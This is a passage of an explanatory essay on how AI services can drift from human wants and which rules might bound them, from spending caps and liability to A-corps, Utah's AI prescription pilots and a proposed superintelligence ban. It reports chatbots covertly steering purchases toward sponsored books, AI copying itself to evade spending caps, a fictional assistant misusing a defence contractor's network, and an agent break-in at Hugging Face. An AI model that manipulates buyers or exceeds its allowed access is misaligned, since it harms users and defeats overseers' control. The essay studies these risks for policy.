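Instead of training on raw ratings, developers can use a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and helps guide training. Sharma and colleagues also tested one that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgement, choosing the answers this model preferred changed the rate of disempowering answers very little. Careful training had removed most of the model's tendency to favour answers that please people at their own expense, but had done little to make it favour less disempowering ones.

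The study can't show how many people were harmed, because the researchers saw only single conversations and not what happened afterwards. It also can't separate Claude's influence from what people already thought or wanted, since many sought validation. Harmful patterns became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or users' willingness to leave ratings had changed.

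### An assistant that sells

In these cases nobody paid the assistant to favour a product, but that is changing. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they reportedly brought in about $100 million in annualised revenue.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a chatbot can steer a purchase. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose one book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the readers said whether they had noticed any steering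 and which books they thought the system had favoured.

| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
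| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

Readers who noticed nothing count as zero in the last column. The five models performed much alike.

Conversation by itself made little difference, since the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not do significantly better than the search page. Instructing the chatbot to persuade readers did increase its influence. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to spot but also weaker, so a seller who wanted to stay unnoticed would lose some sales. Labels barely helped, and most of the influence survived when readers knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books. This makes the result hard to judge by the practical test for manipulation. Either much of the influence was ordinary persuasion, or readers knew that the chatbot was selling to them but did not understand how.

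Each reader then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, so readers steered by the chatbot valued their choice about as much as the others did. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among readers the chatbot had tried to persuade, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by about 1 point among readers who had used the search page.

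The persuasive chatbot raised the share of readers who picked a sponsored book by 39 percentage points compared with the search page. Galbraith could say that the seller had created those wants. Hayek could answer that most readers who had kept their book still wanted it once they knew everything, and that only the few who changed their minds had a complaint. The size of the problem depends heavily on whether one counts the whole increase or only the readers who changed their minds.

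The stakes were also very low. Around two-thirds of the readers preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so many of them probably cared little which book they got. A household might resist much harder when buying a $900 table. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average. A real sponsor has more reason to pay for promotion when its product wouldn't sell on its merits.

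Advertisements written by AI are similarly resistant to disclosure. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that AI matched human experts when advertisements were tailored to people's personalities, and beat them in a second study of 800 participants when advertisements used general appeals such as authority and scarcity. People who recognised that AI had written an advertisement were 21 percentage points less likely to choose it, but the AI advertisements were still preferred overall. This is some evidence that AI's persuasiveness doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of each customer.

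*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey of 48 people, in which 65 per cent called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and only 4 per cent called them acceptable. More than a third of the comments raised trust and objectivity. These preferences are wants too, but people don't express them by buying an advertised product, so they don't appear in the sales figures that guide a seller.

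Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve language models that recommended sponsored products and found that an instruction of about thirty tokens defeated the recommendations. As the title suggests, the instruction requests a table, which probably leaves less room for flattering descriptions. Few people will think to type this each time they shop, but a household's own shopping agent could add it to every request, provided that the agent's developer isn't selling space to the same sponsors.

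## Rules and contracts that keep services bounded

Contracts and laws can limit AI services for many people at once, whereas a household that adds a line to its shopping agent's instructions protects only itself. Different measures strengthen different links between production and human wants. End dates and spending caps help tasks end. Human ownership ties requests to people, and required payouts give those people money to spend. Liability and licences bind every firm in a market, so careful firms are less likely to lose to careless ones. These measures do little about suppliers that create the wants they serve, although a licence could forbid an adviser from taking commissions.

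### Instructions that expire

Suppose the furniture firm has 200 standing instructions, such as the order to keep oak in stock, and its software drops each one after a year unless a manager renews it. If a manager leaves and nobody takes over her instructions, they run for at most another year instead of indefinitely. The firm spends about 33 hours a year on renewals, at ten minutes each, and it also loses working time when someone makes a mistake, as when a workshop stands idle because nobody renewed the order for glue.

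Utah already limits some medical instructions this way. In its pilots for repeat prescriptions, AI can renew a drug that a doctor first prescribed, but only a limited number of times before the patient has to see a clinician, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients seem to like easy renewals. Pavelle of Doctronic, which runs one of the pilots, described repeat use as "off the charts" in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

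Expiry stops working when renewal becomes a formality. A manager could renew all 200 instructions with one click, or have software do it. Limiting the number of renewals is stricter. Utah's agreements with AI companies last at most 12 months and the state can extend them only twice, so after three years a company needs a change in the ordinary rules to continue. But an end date doesn't help if the firm still wants what it is buying. A board set on expansion would renew its order for racking steel every year, even after careful thought.

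### Spending caps

A cap limits how much an instruction can do before it ends. The furniture firm might allow its purchasing system $60,000 a year. If the cap covers only net spending, the system can sell surplus oak, spend the proceeds and keep growing without reaching the cap. If it covers all spending, extra income stays in the firm's account until a person decides what to do with it. A cap set as a percentage of sales is similarly weak because it rises with the business.

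AI systems can also get around a spending cap by splitting a purchase among copies of themselves. If an assistant makes seventeen copies and each may spend $100, together they can spend $1,700, so the cap has to apply to the copies' combined spending.

A cap makes a firm miss profitable purchases that rivals without caps can make, so managers will want to raise any cap that gets in the way. A manager who raised a cap by 10 per cent each month would triple it in a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), and every increase would look like a reward for good work.

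### Liability for the firm that deploys the AI

Liability gives firms a reason to keep such limits by making them pay for harm their AI does to others. It also makes human review worthwhile even when the AI makes fewer errors. The firm and its insurer pay the cost at first, and customers pay some of it through higher prices.

Liability works badly for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets runs an AI system that has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the company expects to lose only $10,000, because it can't lose more than it owns. A safeguard that cost $100,000 and halved the risk would save other people far more than it cost, yet the company would have no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would give it one, provided the insurer could judge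 the risk and set the premium accordingly.

Liability is harder to apply to decoupling, because when a firm switches from tables to racking, nobody suffers a wrong that a court would recognise. Even an obvious victim may struggle to identify whom to sue when many AI systems have worked on the same task.

### Companies that AI runs and people own

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a fictional case that shows how hard it can be to trace an action to a particular AI system. In 2030, a household lets its AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the new connection has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can establish which system authorised this, and some of the systems no longer exist.

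One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it, and a public registry would record who they were. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would recognise only actions that carried its digital certificate, so investigators could trace them to the owners.

The AI manager of an A-corp could give other systems narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. Anyone dealing with those systems could check the permission against the registry in a fraction of a second, and a purchase beyond the limit would fail, like a card payment over its limit. This would make caps and end dates much stronger, since suppliers and banks would enforce them too. The AI manager would still set many of the limits, so they would protect people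 only if the owners or the law had limited the manager first.

Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do today. Courts could hold them personally liable if they ordered the wrongdoing or gave the company too little money to cover likely claims. Other businesses would bear the cost of checking credentials. Arbel and colleagues expect some firms to adopt A-corps voluntarily. But they think the law should eventually require them for AI agents that deal with the public, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-run vehicle never chose to deal with it, and some buyers would rather not know who is selling to them.

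Arbel and colleagues also want the law to be able to influence AI directly, because owners can't supervise everything it does. An AI system needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, so a threat to the A-corp's assets also threatens that goal. The systems in charge would therefore have reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would waste their resources and disappear. On this argument, the surviving A-corps would each pursue a coherent set of goals and respond predictably to fines.

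This is awkward for anyone who prefers bounded services. Drexler wanted useful work from AI without open-ended goals, but Arbel and colleagues' proposal relies on AI that pursues goals over time, and they expect markets to favour such AI. They suggest that an A-corp could pay its AI "employees" by letting them spend some of its resources on their own goals. They recognise that a human owner might prefer to take the money and close the company, but think she could rationally allow such pay if the business did well. Those resources would serve human wants only by keeping the AI productive, even though people owned every share in the company.

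They also respond to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by putting more of the economy under AI control. They argue that AI will take over a growing part of the economy anyway, and that without A-corps the profits may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, perhaps as a basic income. These taxes could reduce output less than taxes on people do, because AI may have no leisure to choose over work. People would also keep the vote, and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or to let A-corps grow only as they proved trustworthy.

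The reply is convincing as a comparison with anonymous AI agents, which are harder to tax or sue, but less so as an answer to Kulveit and colleagues. They doubt that states would keep serving citizens whose work the state no longer needed, and they expect taxes and votes to protect people less. The comparison also leaves out an economy in which people own the companies and still decide what those companies do.

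### A required payout

Owning a company gives people no money to spend until the company pays them. A law could require every company to distribute a minimum share of its profit. US tax law already has a similar rule for real estate investment trusts, which generally must distribute at least 90 per cent of their taxable income.

A payout rule works somewhat like an expiry date, because each year somebody has to decide whether more racking is worth having. The owners can reinvest the money, but the company can't assume that they will. Companies would grow more slowly or have to go to the trouble of raising new money. If all of them faced the same rule, none would gain on the others by keeping more of its profit, though foreign companies might.

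Companies could avoid much of the payout by reporting less profit. A firm that makes 30 and has to distribute 40 per cent of it would pay out 12. If it spends 20 of the 30 on developing new racking machines and records this as a cost, its profit falls to 10 and its payout to 4. The rule would also achieve little if most owners had told an AI-managed fund to reinvest everything automatically. It can't help people who own no shares.

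### A licence to treat acne

Laws can also control which tasks AI may do. Doctors need a licence to prescribe. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. A patient answers questions and scans her face with a phone, and the system proposes a treatment within about 15 minutes.

The system can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as azelaic acid and topical tretinoin, and no pills. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These limits stay in place while the review becomes lighter, in stages that ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes.

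| Stage | Patients | Review | Physician reviews per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 2 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | 1 |
| 3 | After that | A physician checks a 10% sample each month | About 0.1 |

In the third stage, a physician also reviews every case with a side effect or a referral to a human, but routine review takes about a twentieth as much work per prescription as it did at the start. The reduction matters because the company's prices start at $4.99 a month, and a few minutes of two physicians' time would probably cost more than that.

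The purpose of review also changes, from a check that can stop a bad prescription in the first stage to mainly a measure of how often bad ones occur in the third. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a serious error. A 10 per cent sample has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one. Over three months the chance rises to 79 per cent, but by then most of the patients with a bad prescription have used it.

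To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement test is fairly demanding. A system with a true agreement rate of 90 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The safety test is much weaker, because seeing no serious events in 100 patients is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. This hardly matters for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but 100 patients without a serious event would be poor evidence that a dangerous drug was safe to prescribe this way.

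Utah has tightened its requirements for this kind of evidence from Doctronic. The company could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. If prescriptions were split equally among ten groups, the old rule would have allowed a group to advance after only 25.

Nolla pays for the physicians and must carry malpractice insurance or cover claims itself. The state pays for audits, and the first patients bear some of the risk. Every prescription is issued under a physician's licence, though by the third stage that physician may never have looked at most of them. After a serious adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full human review. That makes the reduction in human review easier to reverse than in an ordinary firm, which doesn't have to bring reviewers back.

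In April 2026, Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the earlier Doctronic pilot (KSL, *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*), in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that in such designs review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". However, early data from the State of Utah show that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as with each other. This is encouraging about the quality of its decisions, but it doesn't show whether patients do better.

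Fading review may matter less for the link to human demand than for safety, because a patient still starts each case and the system still can't decide to sell her something else. The subscription is a greater concern, because Nolla earns more if she keeps using a cream she no longer needs. Nolla's reports to the state cover agreement with physicians, referrals and complaints, so they might not show that a satisfied patient is on an unnecessary treatment.

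Licences are also slow to extend. Each of Utah's agreements covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and follows several rounds of review. The state's guidance names five clinical pilots, while an economy has many thousands of kinds of task. Licences therefore suit tasks where a mistake is hard to undo, not routine ones such as ordering oak. A licence's scope could also grow gradually if a state added one more treatment each year. Utah's AI office has to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and may face pressure from both sides.

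### Building tools instead of agents

Some researchers would set the limits earlier, when developers decide what kind of AI to build. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the danger is greatest when one system combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He recommended building "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. To discourage systems that combine all three, he proposed limits on computing power and much stricter liability for their developers. An AI that designs furniture well but knows little else would qualify as Tool AI, as would one that advises on many subjects but never acts on its own.

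In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would form theories from data and another would use them to answer questions, both with explicit estimates of uncertainty. The system could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

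Both proposals address AI that escapes human control, and they would make AI less convenient for its developers and users. They offer less protection against decoupling. A firm could ask a Scientist AI every morning which purchase would raise profit most, and have a few lines of ordinary code place the order. The firm would then have an autonomous buyer, even though the AI has no goals. The guardrail wouldn't necessarily block the order either, because buying racking steel doesn't harm anyone in particular. Tool AI can also sell poorly if customers prefer systems that act for them, which is why Aguirre wants laws as well as better designs.

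### A ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar announced in the US Congress in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

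The announcement cited the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for the bill as unclear at the time, and the bill has not become law.

The ban's definition would cover AI that can, or could easily be modified to, "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Language models already match people at many kinds of work, so a court could apply the first part of the definition to products on sale. Reason magazine objected on these grounds in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

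As a way to prevent decoupling, the definition could cover both too much and too little, because it concerns what a system can do rather than who sets its tasks. If a court treated a collection of services as one system, the ban would cover Drexler's whole model, including services that stop after every job. But it might not cover Alexander's steelmaker and robot maker, since two companies can trade indefinitely using narrow AI that is good only at making steel and robots. The ban would harm developers and everyone who would have benefited from more capable services.

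Developers could also move abroad, or foreign rivals could build what American companies are not allowed to. Sanders and Casar propose international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls in response. Arbel and colleagues, who face the same problem with A-corps, think large countries acting alone could give others strong reasons to follow, and point to international banking standards as a model.

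A large country has the most influence over foreign companies that want to sell to its people. It can shut a furniture maker that ignores its rules out of its market, and the company loses customers it needs. The threat means much less to a steelmaker and a robot maker abroad that sell only to each other.
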